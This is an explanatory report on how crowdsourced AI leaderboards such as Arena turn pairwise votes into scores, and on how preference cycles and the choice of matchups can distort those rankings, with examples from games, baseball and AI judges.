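# How nontransitivity and matchup selection distort crowdsourced rankings of AI models

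## How votes between two anonymous answers become a ranking

Crowdsourced leaderboards rank AI models by the votes of ordinary users. A user types a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into one score per model and sorts the models by score. The procedure comes from chess and the statistics of paired comparisons, as does its central assumption that a single number captures how strong a competitor is.

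The largest such ranking is Arena, which opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its present name in early 2026. Its first table, published after one week in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), covered nine models and about 4,700 votes. The text table posted on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026) covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Six of the original nine models hold its last six places.

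### From a prompt to a counted vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site runs each comparison, or battle. The site suggests no prompts, so users ask whatever they like. Two models answer side by side, and users who see no difference can keep chatting until they do. They then vote for one of the two models, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and the site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are shown do not count, and the site draws a new pair of models after every vote, even within the same chat.

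A platform's pairing rule is the set of probabilities with which it draws each pair of models. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least a fifth of battles include two. The other model can be an unreleased one under a codename. Arena typically gives public models equal chances of selection, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity" and user experience. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before Arena lists it.

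The ranking calculation excludes some votes. In the early years the operators used keywords to drop conversations that revealed a model's name or maker, and a moderation tool flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records later filters. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users whose voting patterns looked statistically anomalous, and in October 2025 it removed the rare battles in which both answers came from the same model through two different connections.

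Since March 2026 Arena has also converted 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random models, and since 12 May it has counted the votes from these battles. They involve longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena reports two biases in these votes: users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model to keep the biases out of the models' scores.

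### Why Arena gave up Elo

At first Arena scored models as chess federations score players, with the system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Each model carries a rating R. Before a battle between A and B, the formula gives A's expected result:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the battle A's rating moves towards the actual result S, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie:

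new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E)

The constant K sets how far one vote can move a rating, and Arena used K = 4. If two models are rated 1,000, each has an expected result of ½, so the winner rises to 1,002 and the loser falls to 998. A model rated 400 points below its opponent has an expected result of 1/11, so it gains about 3.6 points if it wins.

Because each update starts from the current ratings, recent battles count more than old ones. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and meet 200 times, with A winning the first hundred battles and B the second hundred. Halfway through, A leads by roughly 250 points. At the end, A trails by about 160, although each has won half the battles. If the order of the votes were reversed, A would finish about 160 points ahead. Real votes don't arrive in such streaks, but their order still affects the ranking. The blog post *You Don't Know LMSYS* shows that Arena's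 ranking comes out quite different when the same votes are processed in reverse.

This is useful for rating a chess player who improves over the years, but much less useful for a model whose weights never change. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the academic group that then ran the site, gives this as one reason for the switch in December 2023. The other was that chess ratings have to work for players around the world, whereas Arena holds every vote in one place and can use them all at once. The operators had already tried to reduce the variability by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and computing Elo ratings for each shuffle. That gave stable scores, but the confidence intervals were too wide.

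### The Bradley-Terry fit and the 400-point scale

The replacement was the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor one strength, ξ, and predicts each battle from the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B)))

The strengths come from a maximum-likelihood fit, which finds the set of strengths that makes the whole record of votes most probable under the formula. In the plain version of the fit, each model's predicted number of wins over all its battles equals the number it actually won, with a tie counting as half a win and half a loss. The order of the votes does not affect the result. In the example above, A and B would receive equal strengths.

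Unlike the plain version, Arena's version gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs and adjusts for the style of the answers.

To keep the familiar look of chess ratings, Arena stretches the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174 points per unit, and shifts them all by the same constant. The result is the Arena score. In points, the formula reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(lead of A over B)/400))

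A 400-point lead means predicted odds of ten to one that the higher-scored model wins. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so they wouldn't change if Arena added 100 points to every score. A score of 1,500 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

| Lead in points | Odds for the leader | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 to 1 | 50.3% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
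| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

The win rates in the table count each tie as half a win. Over a thousand battles, a model with a 2-point lead should win about 503 to 497. Few users would notice that difference in daily use, but it is enough to separate first place from second on a leaderboard.

### How the fit scores a pair that never met

Suppose model A has won 60 of its 90 battles against model B, which is odds of two to one, and B has won 75 of its 100 battles against model C, or three to one. A and C have never met. On the points scale, A leads B by 400 × log₁₀ 2, about 120 points, and B leads C by 400 × log₁₀ 3, about 191. If C is at 1,000, then B is at 1,191 and A at 1,311. A's 311-point lead over C corresponds to odds of six to one, the product of the two known odds. The fit therefore predicts that A would win 86% of battles against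 C, based entirely on their results against B.

A large ranking relies heavily on this kind of inference. Arena's 427 text models form 90,951 possible pairs. Nine million votes spread evenly would give each pair about 100, but the actual spread is far from even because models arrive and retire at different times. The leading model of November 2026 has presumably never faced the small models of spring 2023, yet the table places them on one scale through chains of intermediate opponents. Even with 100 votes, a pair's win rate has a standard error of five percentage points, which is about 35 points on the Arena scale when the two models are nearly even. Scores can be much more precise than that only because the fit pools evidence across opponents, which is valid only if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

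The strongest of these assumptions is that each model has one strength, the same against every opponent. In the example, the votes don't rule out that C beats A. The three models would then form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, which no three strength scores can reproduce. Statisticians call this misspecification, and collecting more votes does not fix it. Zheng and colleagues had listed a "unique order" among the properties a good benchmark should have, so a single ranking was a design goal from the start. They did check their Elo scores against the observed win rates, and found that the scores predicted them "relatively well".

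Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley-Terry formula may be wrong for real models. They correctly argue that the fit still has a well-defined target, the set of strengths whose predicted win rates come closest to the true ones when all pairs count equally, and that suitably computed confidence intervals remain valid for that target in large samples. But a narrow interval shows only that Arena has estimated the closest-fitting score precisely. The predicted win rates could still be far from the true ones.

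The fit also requires the models, the users and the kinds of prompt to stay roughly the same while the votes come in. This is hard to verify, as an early case shows. Until December 2023, the site counted two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 as one model. When LMSYS separated them, the March version scored 1,201 and its June replacement 1,152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the older one. Users might have preferred the older version, but the site had retired it in June, so it had never been compared with the models added later, and the users or their prompts might have changed over the summer. LMSYS put the old version back online, and its results held up after 1,000 new votes. This suggests that the preference was real, at least among the users of that month. Models that companies host themselves can still break the stability condition, since their behaviour can change without notice.

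Finally, the battles must link all the models into one connected network. If the models in one group had only battled each other, Arena could add 500 points to each of their scores without changing the probability of any recorded vote, so the votes could not determine where the group ranks relative to the other models. A milder form of the problem arises when a model has won all its battles. Its fitted score then rises without limit, because a higher score always makes an unbroken run of wins more likely. Small platforms have to guard against this. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks twelve models on data-analysis tasks from 2,038 votes, and it adds a penalty on extreme strengths to steady the scores of models with few battles or very one-sided records.

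### Arena in late 2026

The research project is now a company, LMArena. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). It raised a further $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January to $100 million by June, an increase that Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, attributes to the paid evaluation service.

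Arena sells that service to businesses and to AI developers, including the kind of company whose models it ranks. In its October funding announcement, Arena wrote that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it is taking on this role (quoted in Chinese in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). Selling to the companies it ranks makes open methods more important, though it does not show that the ranking is biased. Arena is more open than many evaluators. It has released the code that computes the scores as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, and it also publishes some of its votes.

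The votes can also be used to train models. In October 2026 Arena (2026) described training image models on five million of its users' preferences, which moved one of them up to second place on Arena's own text-to-image ranking. A quirk in how the public votes can therefore affect the models themselves as well as their scores.

The margins at the top of the text table are small. On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder shared 1,512, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came fifth with 1,507. By the formula, the leader should win 51% of its battles against the runner-up and about 54% against the tenth-place model, which had 1,501. Three points separated sixth place from tenth. Arena (2026) put the top two models in the software and IT category at 1,549 and 1,548. Arena also publishes a rank spread for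 each model, which is the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow.

These gaps are so narrow that a five-point error in the tenth model's favour would lift it to sixth. A reader who wants to rely on the order, on Arena or any ranking built the same way, therefore has reason to check whether the votes contain cycles strong enough to matter among the models being compared. It is also useful to know which models faced each other, because when a single score per model does not fit the votes, the mix of opponents can influence that score. The mix of prompts matters too, since a model that is excellent at code and mediocre at poetry will rise or fall with the share of each.

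The ranking also depends on which models are entered and how. Arena lets developers test several unreleased variants under codenames before choosing one to release, and the scores of the others need not appear. Another question is how firm the order is, and how few votes it would take to change the leader. The ranking method matters too. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues studied ranking methods for language models and noted inconsistent results under Elo. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), they compared four common methods and found that the choice of method, and even its implementation, could change the ranking produced from the same votes.

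## Testing the votes for cycles

Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against B, and B wins 70% of its battles against C. Whether one score per model can describe all three depends on how often A beats C. Statisticians use several increasingly strict conditions for how often A must win.

| Condition | Requirement for A against C | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A wins at least half the time | 50% or more |
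| Moderate stochastic transitivity | A wins at least as often as the favourite in the closer of the other two pairs | 60% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | A wins at least as often as the favourite in the more lopsided of the other two pairs | 70% or more |
| Bradley-Terry model | The two odds multiply: 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to one | Exactly 77.8% |

The conditions are called "stochastic" because they concern win probabilities, so A can still lose any single battle. A ranking needs at least weak transitivity. Toyoda (2026) explains in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that if it holds for every three models, the win rates define one order, possibly with ties. Each model then wins at least half its battles against any model below it. If weak transitivity fails and no pair is exactly even, some three models form a cycle.

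*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) defines strong transitivity to mean that a better model does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. If every pair meets equally often, the better model then gets at least as many wins. A Bradley-Terry fit to such votes ranks the models by total wins, so it never places a worse model above a better one, even where its predicted win rates are off. If only weak transitivity holds, the fit can rank a worse model above a better one even when every pair meets equally often.

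### A clear order that the fit gets wrong

Votes can fail to match the Bradley-Terry model without containing a cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) constructs a case in which the fit reverses two competitors. In round numbers, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time, so the majorities follow the order A, B, C. If the three pairs meet equally often, B wins 64% of its battles overall and A only 60%, because B beats C so often. The fit therefore puts B about 20 points ahead of A and predicts that B wins 53% of their battles, although B actually wins 40%.

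Xing attributes such patterns to people noticing some differences more easily than others. C's answers might contain subtle errors that users overlook when they compare C with A, while B's advantage over C is obvious. In Xing's model, uneven attention can put the wrong AI model first, but it cannot by itself create a true cycle, because each majority still favours the better answer.

Each win rate can be converted into a lead in points. Xing proves that Bradley-Terry can reproduce a table of win rates exactly if and only if these leads add up to zero around every loop of pairs that returns to the model where it began. In the example, A leads B by 70 points, B leads C by 346 and C trails A by 70, so the total is 346 and Bradley-Terry can't reproduce the table exactly.

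*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) expresses the condition in odds. Each model must have one positive number, and the odds that one model beats another must equal the first model's number divided by the second's. The paper shows that when no such numbers exist, each pair influences the closest-fitting scores in proportion to how often its two models were compared. In Xing's example, A would rank first if B and C were rarely compared.

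### Where cycles come from

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that preferences form a cycle when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, model A may give the most accurate but dullest answers, model C the least accurate but liveliest, and model B answers that are in between on both counts. A user who overlooks small differences in accuracy prefers B to A and C to B because the writing is livelier. The same user prefers A to C because the difference in accuracy is too large to overlook.

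Cycles can also appear when people combine several measurements of a model. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and treated each measure, such as accuracy, running time or output length, as a vote between pairs of models. Cycles were widespread once the paper combined accuracy with efficiency. However, a subject counted as cyclic if any three of six measures produced a single cycle, which is an easy standard to meet.

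Cycles can also arise among voters who are each perfectly consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described the classic case in 1785. Take three groups of equal size:

- The first group ranks the models A, B, C.
- The second ranks them B, C, A.
- The third ranks them C, A, B.

The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each of these preferences therefore wins two-thirds of the votes. The cycle would disappear if any one group made up more than half of the voters, because its order would then win every pair.

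On a leaderboard, the groups might be speakers of different languages or people with different tasks. If groups like Condorcet's cause a cycle, ranking the models separately for each group removes it, because each group has a clear order. Separate rankings would not help if each user prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) rightly warn against treating all cycles as errors in the data, since people's preferences can be cyclic.

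### The three-model 60% cycle

Real voters are less reliable than the voters in Condorcet's example. If each user picks their group's preferred model only 80% of the time, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 60% of battles each, down from two-thirds. These win rates are a useful test case for any ranking method.

Each model wins 60% of its battles against one opponent and 40% against the other. If all pairs meet equally often, each model wins half its battles overall, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Every prediction is off by ten percentage points, and collecting more votes doesn't reduce the error.

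A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points on the Arena scale, and the three leads add up to 211 points around the loop. For comparison, 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena's text table in November 2026. Someone who saw three equal scores would conclude that the choice between A and C hardly matters, although users prefer C 60% of the time.

### Building the table and splitting it in two

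A test for cycles starts with a table of win rates for each pair of models. The analyst has to decide how to handle ties and pairs with few votes. Xing took 57,477 early Chatbot Arena battles, dropped the 31% that were ties, and kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. Restricting the data to models that formed one connected network left 32 models, 74 of their 496 possible pairs, and 15,001 votes.

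The next step is to fit Bradley-Terry scores and compare the predicted win rates with the observed ones. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, square each gap, multiply it by the number of votes on the pair and sum the results. A large total means the fit is poor, but the total does not measure how much of the table a ranking can still explain.

HodgeRank, a method from Jiang and colleagues, measures this by using the Hodge decomposition to split every lead into two parts. The order part is the difference between the two models' scores. The cyclic part is the remainder, in which each model's gains against some opponents cancel its losses against others.

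Take three models whose pairs have equal weight. A leads B by 100 points, B leads C by 140 and A leads C by 60. When every pair has met, a model's HodgeRank score is its average lead over all the models, counting zero against itself:

- A scores (100 + 60 + 0) / 3, or about 53.
- B scores (−100 + 140 + 0) / 3, or about 13.
- C scores (−60 − 140 + 0) / 3, or about −67.

The differences between these scores form the order part, and subtracting them from the observed leads gives the cyclic part.

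| Pair | Win rate | Observed lead | Order part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 64% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| B over C | 69% | 140 | 80 | 60 |
| A over C | 59% | 60 | 120 | −60 |

The cyclic part runs from A to B to C and back to A, at 60 points a step. The sum of the squared entries is 33,200 for the observed leads, 22,400 for the order part and 10,800 for the cyclic part. The sums for the two parts always add up to the sum for the observed leads, so the cyclic share is 10,800 / 33,200, or 33%.

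Yet this table contains no cycle, since A beats both of the others and B beats C. Singh and Davidov also stress that a cyclic part produces a true cycle only when it is strong enough to overcome the order part. With the scores above, the cyclic part would have to exceed 120 points a step for C to beat A. In the 60% cycle, the order part is zero, so any cyclic part produces a cycle, and the cyclic share is 100%.

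A low cyclic share can also hide a cycle among the top models. If a weak model D is added to the 60% cycle, and A, B and C each beat it by 400 points, the cyclic share of the four-model table falls to 3% because the large leads over D dominate the sum of squares. A, B and C still form a cycle, so no order among them is right. For a leaderboard that includes models from several years, the share should therefore be computed again for the leading models alone.

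Real tables also have gaps, in which case HodgeRank finds the scores by weighted least squares, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. Missing pairs can also hide inconsistency in longer loops. Jiang and colleagues show a network of comparisons in which every triangle is consistent but a loop through six competitors is not. They suggest that if most of the inconsistency lies in triangles, the broad order is probably sound and only the order of close neighbours is in doubt. This is a rough guide at best. Once every pair has met, any loop breaks down into triangles, so all the inconsistency counts as lying in triangles, even when it involves models far apart in the ranking. It is more informative to look at which triangles have the largest totals.

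### Simulating the noise

Even if Bradley-Terry were exactly right, a finite number of votes would leave some cyclic part in the table. Simulation shows how much to expect:

1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to the real votes and record the cyclic share.
2. For each pair, draw the same number of votes as it really received, using the fitted win probability.
3. Compute the cyclic share of the simulated table.
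4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Count how often a simulated share is at least as large as the real one. This fraction is the p-value.

The simulation has no true cycles, so any cyclic share in the simulated votes is noise. Xing ran 2,000 simulation rounds on the Chatbot Arena votes. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulated votes and was 4.2% in the real votes, with a p-value of 0.008.

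When three models are evenly matched and each pair has 100 votes, the total around the loop has a standard error of about 60 points, so the 60% cycle's total of 211 points is clearly distinguishable from noise. With 20 votes per pair, the standard error is about 135 points, and the same total could easily be due to noise. If each model beats the next only 53% of the time, the total is 63 points, and the cycle would usually go undetected even with 100 votes per pair.

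An older approach counts the sets of three models in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced it in 1940, and it remains common, but it treats a 51% majority and a 90% majority alike. Singh and Davidov compared it with their own test on simulated contests among 30 competitors, with ten comparisons for each pair and a numerical margin for each result. The count detected the cyclic pattern in 7.8% of runs, and their test detected it in 81.8%. Votes carry less information than margins, so the gap on a leaderboard may differ. Singh and Davidov also offer a version of their test for the Bradley-Terry model, but consider it not fully satisfactory because it ignores the fact that votes are binary.

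The simulation assumes that votes are independent, which is doubtful when one person can vote many times. In *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, Luo and Liu (2026) simulated 18 equally strong competitors with nine votes on each of 54 pairs, then applied a Bradley-Terry test for differences in strength. The false-positive rate should have been 5%, but it was 59% when votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.10.

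That test detects differences in strength rather than cycles, but correlated votes affect both kinds of test in the same way, by making win rates noisier than the calculation assumes. With nine votes on a pair, a correlation of 0.10 multiplies the variance by 1 + 8 × 0.10, or 1.8. With 100 votes, a correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles it. A platform that knows which votes came from the same user should therefore include that dependence in its simulations.

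No real win-rate table fits Bradley-Terry perfectly, so with enough votes the simulation test will reject the model over a misfit too small to affect anyone's choice. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) deals with this by testing whether the distance from a win-rate table to the closest Bradley-Terry table exceeds a chosen tolerance. For a leaderboard, the size of the misfit in percentage points is more useful than the p-value.

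### When a test finds no cycle

A test can check only loops in which voters compared each model with the next, so it cannot find a cycle among three models if two of them were never compared. Singh and Davidov prove that their statistic is always zero when the comparisons form no loops. In Xing's data, setting the scores of 32 models uses 31 of the 74 compared pairs, which leaves 43 independent loops to check. The test did not cover the other 422 possible pairs.

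Even with complete data, failing to find a cycle is weak evidence that the models have a consistent order. Most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis and reject it only if the votes strongly contradict it, so a small sample will nearly always pass. Toyoda's test instead takes a violation of weak transitivity as the null hypothesis, and concludes that there is an order only if the votes rule out a cycle in every set of three models.

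The test measures how far the observed win rates would have to move to allow a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of battles. The smallest change that would allow a cycle is a drop in A's win rate against C to 50%, so the result depends on how firmly the votes rule out that drop. At the usual 5% level, the test would need about 105 votes on each pair to declare an order. Toyoda also tried the test on the 60% cycle, with between 100 and 900 votes on each pair. It never declared an order in 2,000 runs at each sample size.

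An earlier test by Björn Haddenhorst and colleagues (2021) has the same aim, but its guarantee requires every pair's win rate to differ from 50% by at least a margin fixed in advance. In Toyoda's simulations with two exactly even pairs, it falsely declared an order more often as votes were added. This is a serious drawback because closely matched models are normal at the top of a leaderboard. Toyoda's own test avoids this problem but needs the same number of votes on every pair, which no large leaderboard has.

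Luo and Liu ask whether the results contain more order than coin flips would produce. They give two examples with the same five competitors and 16 comparisons. In one, the order part makes up 86% of the total, which coin flips would match about once in 2,300 tries. In the other, it makes up 6%, and coin flips would produce at least that much 90% of the time. The least-squares fit still returns a ranking in the second example, with one competitor first, three tied and one last. A ranking procedure produces an order from any connected set of results, so getting a ranking is not evidence that the competitors have an underlying order.

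### How many votes it takes

Equally strong models often appear to form cycles by chance. If A, B and C are equally strong and no pair ends in a tie, the three majority results have eight equally likely combinations. Six of them are consistent with an order, as Luo and Liu note, and two are cycles, so three equal models form an apparent cycle one time in four. Fifty equal models make 19,600 sets of three, and about 4,900 of those would look like cycles. Without the vote counts, a screenshot of a three-model cycle is therefore very weak evidence that the cycle is real.

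Showing that a cycle is real requires enough votes to establish all three majorities. Telling a 53% win rate from 50% takes about 2,200 votes on one pair, for a test with a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 51% from 50% takes nearly 20,000, and 51% is roughly the win rate predicted for the first-ranked model against the second on Arena's text table in November 2026.

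The total around a loop is easier to measure, because it combines the evidence from three pairs. About 725 votes on each pair would usually be enough to detect a 53% cycle this way, if the analyst chose the three models before looking at the results. But a nonzero total proves only that Bradley-Terry does not fit, since the worked table above has a total of 180 points and no cycle.

The number of votes needed grows quickly with the number of models. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so 2,200 votes on each pair makes about 2.7 million. Testing that many pairs at the 5% level would also produce about 61 false alarms if all the models were equal. Guarding against even one false alarm would take about 6,800 votes on each pair, or 8.3 million in total. For all 427 models on Arena's text table, even 2,200 votes on each pair would require about 200 million, more than twenty times the number Arena had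 collected. A platform that wants to know whether its leaders form a cycle would do better to pick the top five or six models and collect votes on the 10 or 15 pairs among them.

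## How strong cycles are in games, sport and AI comparisons

Few researchers have measured cycles in human votes on AI models, because voters have compared most pairs of models too few times. Games and sport provide more evidence, since the same competitors can play each other dozens or hundreds of times. The most detailed measurements on AI models come from AI judges, models that compare other models' answers and can cover every pair at modest cost.

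### Board games and video games

In rock-paper-scissors, each choice beats one rival and loses to the other. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) points out that people rarely play it as a test of skill. The paper argues that the games people enjoy have a strong order, so that practice improves results, but also have several styles of play that do about equally well overall. Each style has an edge over some of the others, which creates cycles. At the highest level, style matters less and skill decides most games. The very bottom also has little variety, because few strategies lose to everyone. Cycles should therefore be most common at intermediate skill, which corresponds to the widest part of the spinning top.

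They tested this on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, usually with about 1,000 artificial players per game. To get players of different strengths, they varied how far ahead a search program looked and added some programs that tried to lose. They looked for the mix of players that no opponent could beat on average, set those players aside as the top group, and repeated the search among the rest. If a game's players can be strictly ranked, every group has one member. Larger groups form when the strengths of many players offset each other. In all nine games, the groups were largest among players of middling strength. On a 3×3 Go board, even the strongest players formed groups of more than one.

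The paper also proves that full-sized Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but these strategies are nothing like human play. Each one identifies itself through its early moves, identifies its opponent the same way, and then plays to win or lose depending on which strategy it faces.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, collected more than a billion records of human games from two chess sites. From the larger site, Lichess, they sampled 120,000 games per month. They sorted players into rating bands, treated each band as one competitor, and counted the cycles of three bands. The count peaked at ratings between 1,300 and 1,700 in every year they studied. *JiangJun* (2023) applied a similar method to more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and also found the most cycles at middle ratings.

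The billion games make this evidence look stronger than it is. Each band mixes many players with different styles, so a cycle among bands need not mean a cycle among individual players. The count also ignores how much one band beats another by, and bands with nearly equal ratings can easily form cycles by chance. Sanjaya and colleagues also filled in missing results between bands with Elo's predictions, which can never form a cycle. Results are most likely to be missing at the extremes, where there are few players, so the method could find fewer cycles there even if they were just as common. Most players have ratings between 1,300 and 1,700, which is also where the count of cycles peaks.

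Individual players look more orderly. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) analysed 4.7 million Lichess games among more than 40,000 strong players, and 1.7 million tournament games among 20,000 StarCraft II players. It gave each player two numbers, one for strength and one for how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. When restricted to pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fit gave a complete order. The StarCraft results were less orderly, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

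Bertrand and colleagues conclude that both games have an order but do not fit Elo's formula, which requires A's lead over C to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. This makes Xing's constructed example, in which Bradley-Terry reverses two competitors without any cycle, more plausible. But the model they fit can describe only a complete order or a cycle that includes every player. The result shows that order dominates in chess, but does not rule out cycles among a few players.

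### A baseball league

Baseball teams meet often, and managers choose players and tactics to suit the opponent. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, studied the American League from 2010 to 2018, when it had 14 or 15 teams. They extended the Bradley-Terry model with a matchup effect, which raises or lowers one team's chances against a particular opponent. The model sorts the roughly 100 pairs of teams into a few groups and estimates one effect per group, rather than one per pair.

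They fitted both models to a random 70% of each season's games, predicted the remaining 30%, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The matchup model predicted better in all nine seasons, though neither model predicted baseball well. A coin toss scores 0.693 on their measure of prediction error. Averaged over the seasons, Bradley-Terry lowered that error by 0.017 and the matchup model lowered it by 0.047, or 2.8 times as much.

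In 2018, for example, Baltimore won 11 of its 19 games against Tampa Bay despite ranking well below it. The matchup model estimated Baltimore's matchup advantage at about 135 points on the Arena scale, with a 95% interval from 63 to 212. Tampa Bay ranked sixth under Bradley-Terry and fifth under the matchup model, which attributed less of those losses to general weakness.

Better predictions do not prove that the league contained cycles, since a matchup effect can change how strongly a team is favored without changing which team is favored. Some of the effects may also be temporary. Teams usually play each other several times in a row, and a random split puts games from the same week in both the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it. An injury that week could then look like a lasting matchup advantage. Spearing and colleagues also left out home advantage, but this probably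 matters less, because most pairs of teams split their home games fairly evenly.

### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

AlpacaEval is an automatic ranking in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo. It ranks models by their win rate against this baseline. Adding a model takes relatively few comparisons because it faces only one opponent, but the ranking is reliable only if results against that opponent reflect how the models would do against each other.

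Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 20 models and AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, using GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Because AI judges often favour an answer for its position, they showed each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the judge's stated probabilities. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

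For any three models, their main measure is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's three preferences are inconsistent. This includes cases with ties, such as when A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. They also repeated the count without ties, treating every preference, however slight, as a win, so that only true cycles remained.

| Strength gaps among the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
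|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well above B, B well above C | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| A well above B, B close to C | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| A close to B, B well above C | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the inconsistency therefore involves ties. Even for three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed true cycles on only 2.9% of instructions, compared with 25% for a judge tossing a coin for each pair. GPT-4-Turbo was most inconsistent when the models were close in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern, probably because it could barely tell the answers apart. Swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions.

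A yes-or-no count doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete reversal, so Xu and colleagues added a second measure. For each pair in a group of three models, they used Bradley-Terry to predict the judge's preference from its preferences on the other two pairs, then measured how far the prediction was from the actual preference, with zero meaning perfect agreement. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the average distance rose from 0.112 for widely spaced models to 0.143 for close ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 for both groups.

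Xu and colleagues attribute the inconsistency partly to position bias and partly to the judge's reasoning. For the three closest models, their counts suggest mainly position bias. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was inconsistent on 68 instructions, and on 67 of these at least one preference changed when the answers swapped places. It was inconsistent on only one of the 217 instructions where order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason before deciding made it less sensitive to order, but raised the number of inconsistent instructions from 68 to 153. A checklist of criteria lowered that number only from 68 to 64.

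Averaging over all 805 instructions left no cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's win rates for any of the 1,140 possible sets of three among the 20 models. When Xu and colleagues instead used one judgement per pair, with the answers in random order, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. The more careful procedure had evidently removed this cycle, so some cycles in AI-judged rankings may come from how the judge is used.

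### How the baseline changes the ranking

A ranking against a fixed baseline can be wrong even without a cycle. In the careful version of the experiment, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% when the judge compared them directly. Against Claude 3 Opus, however, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. A ranking with Claude 3 Opus as the baseline would therefore put GPT-4-Turbo about 33 points ahead of GPT-4o on the Arena scale, although the two were even in the direct comparison.

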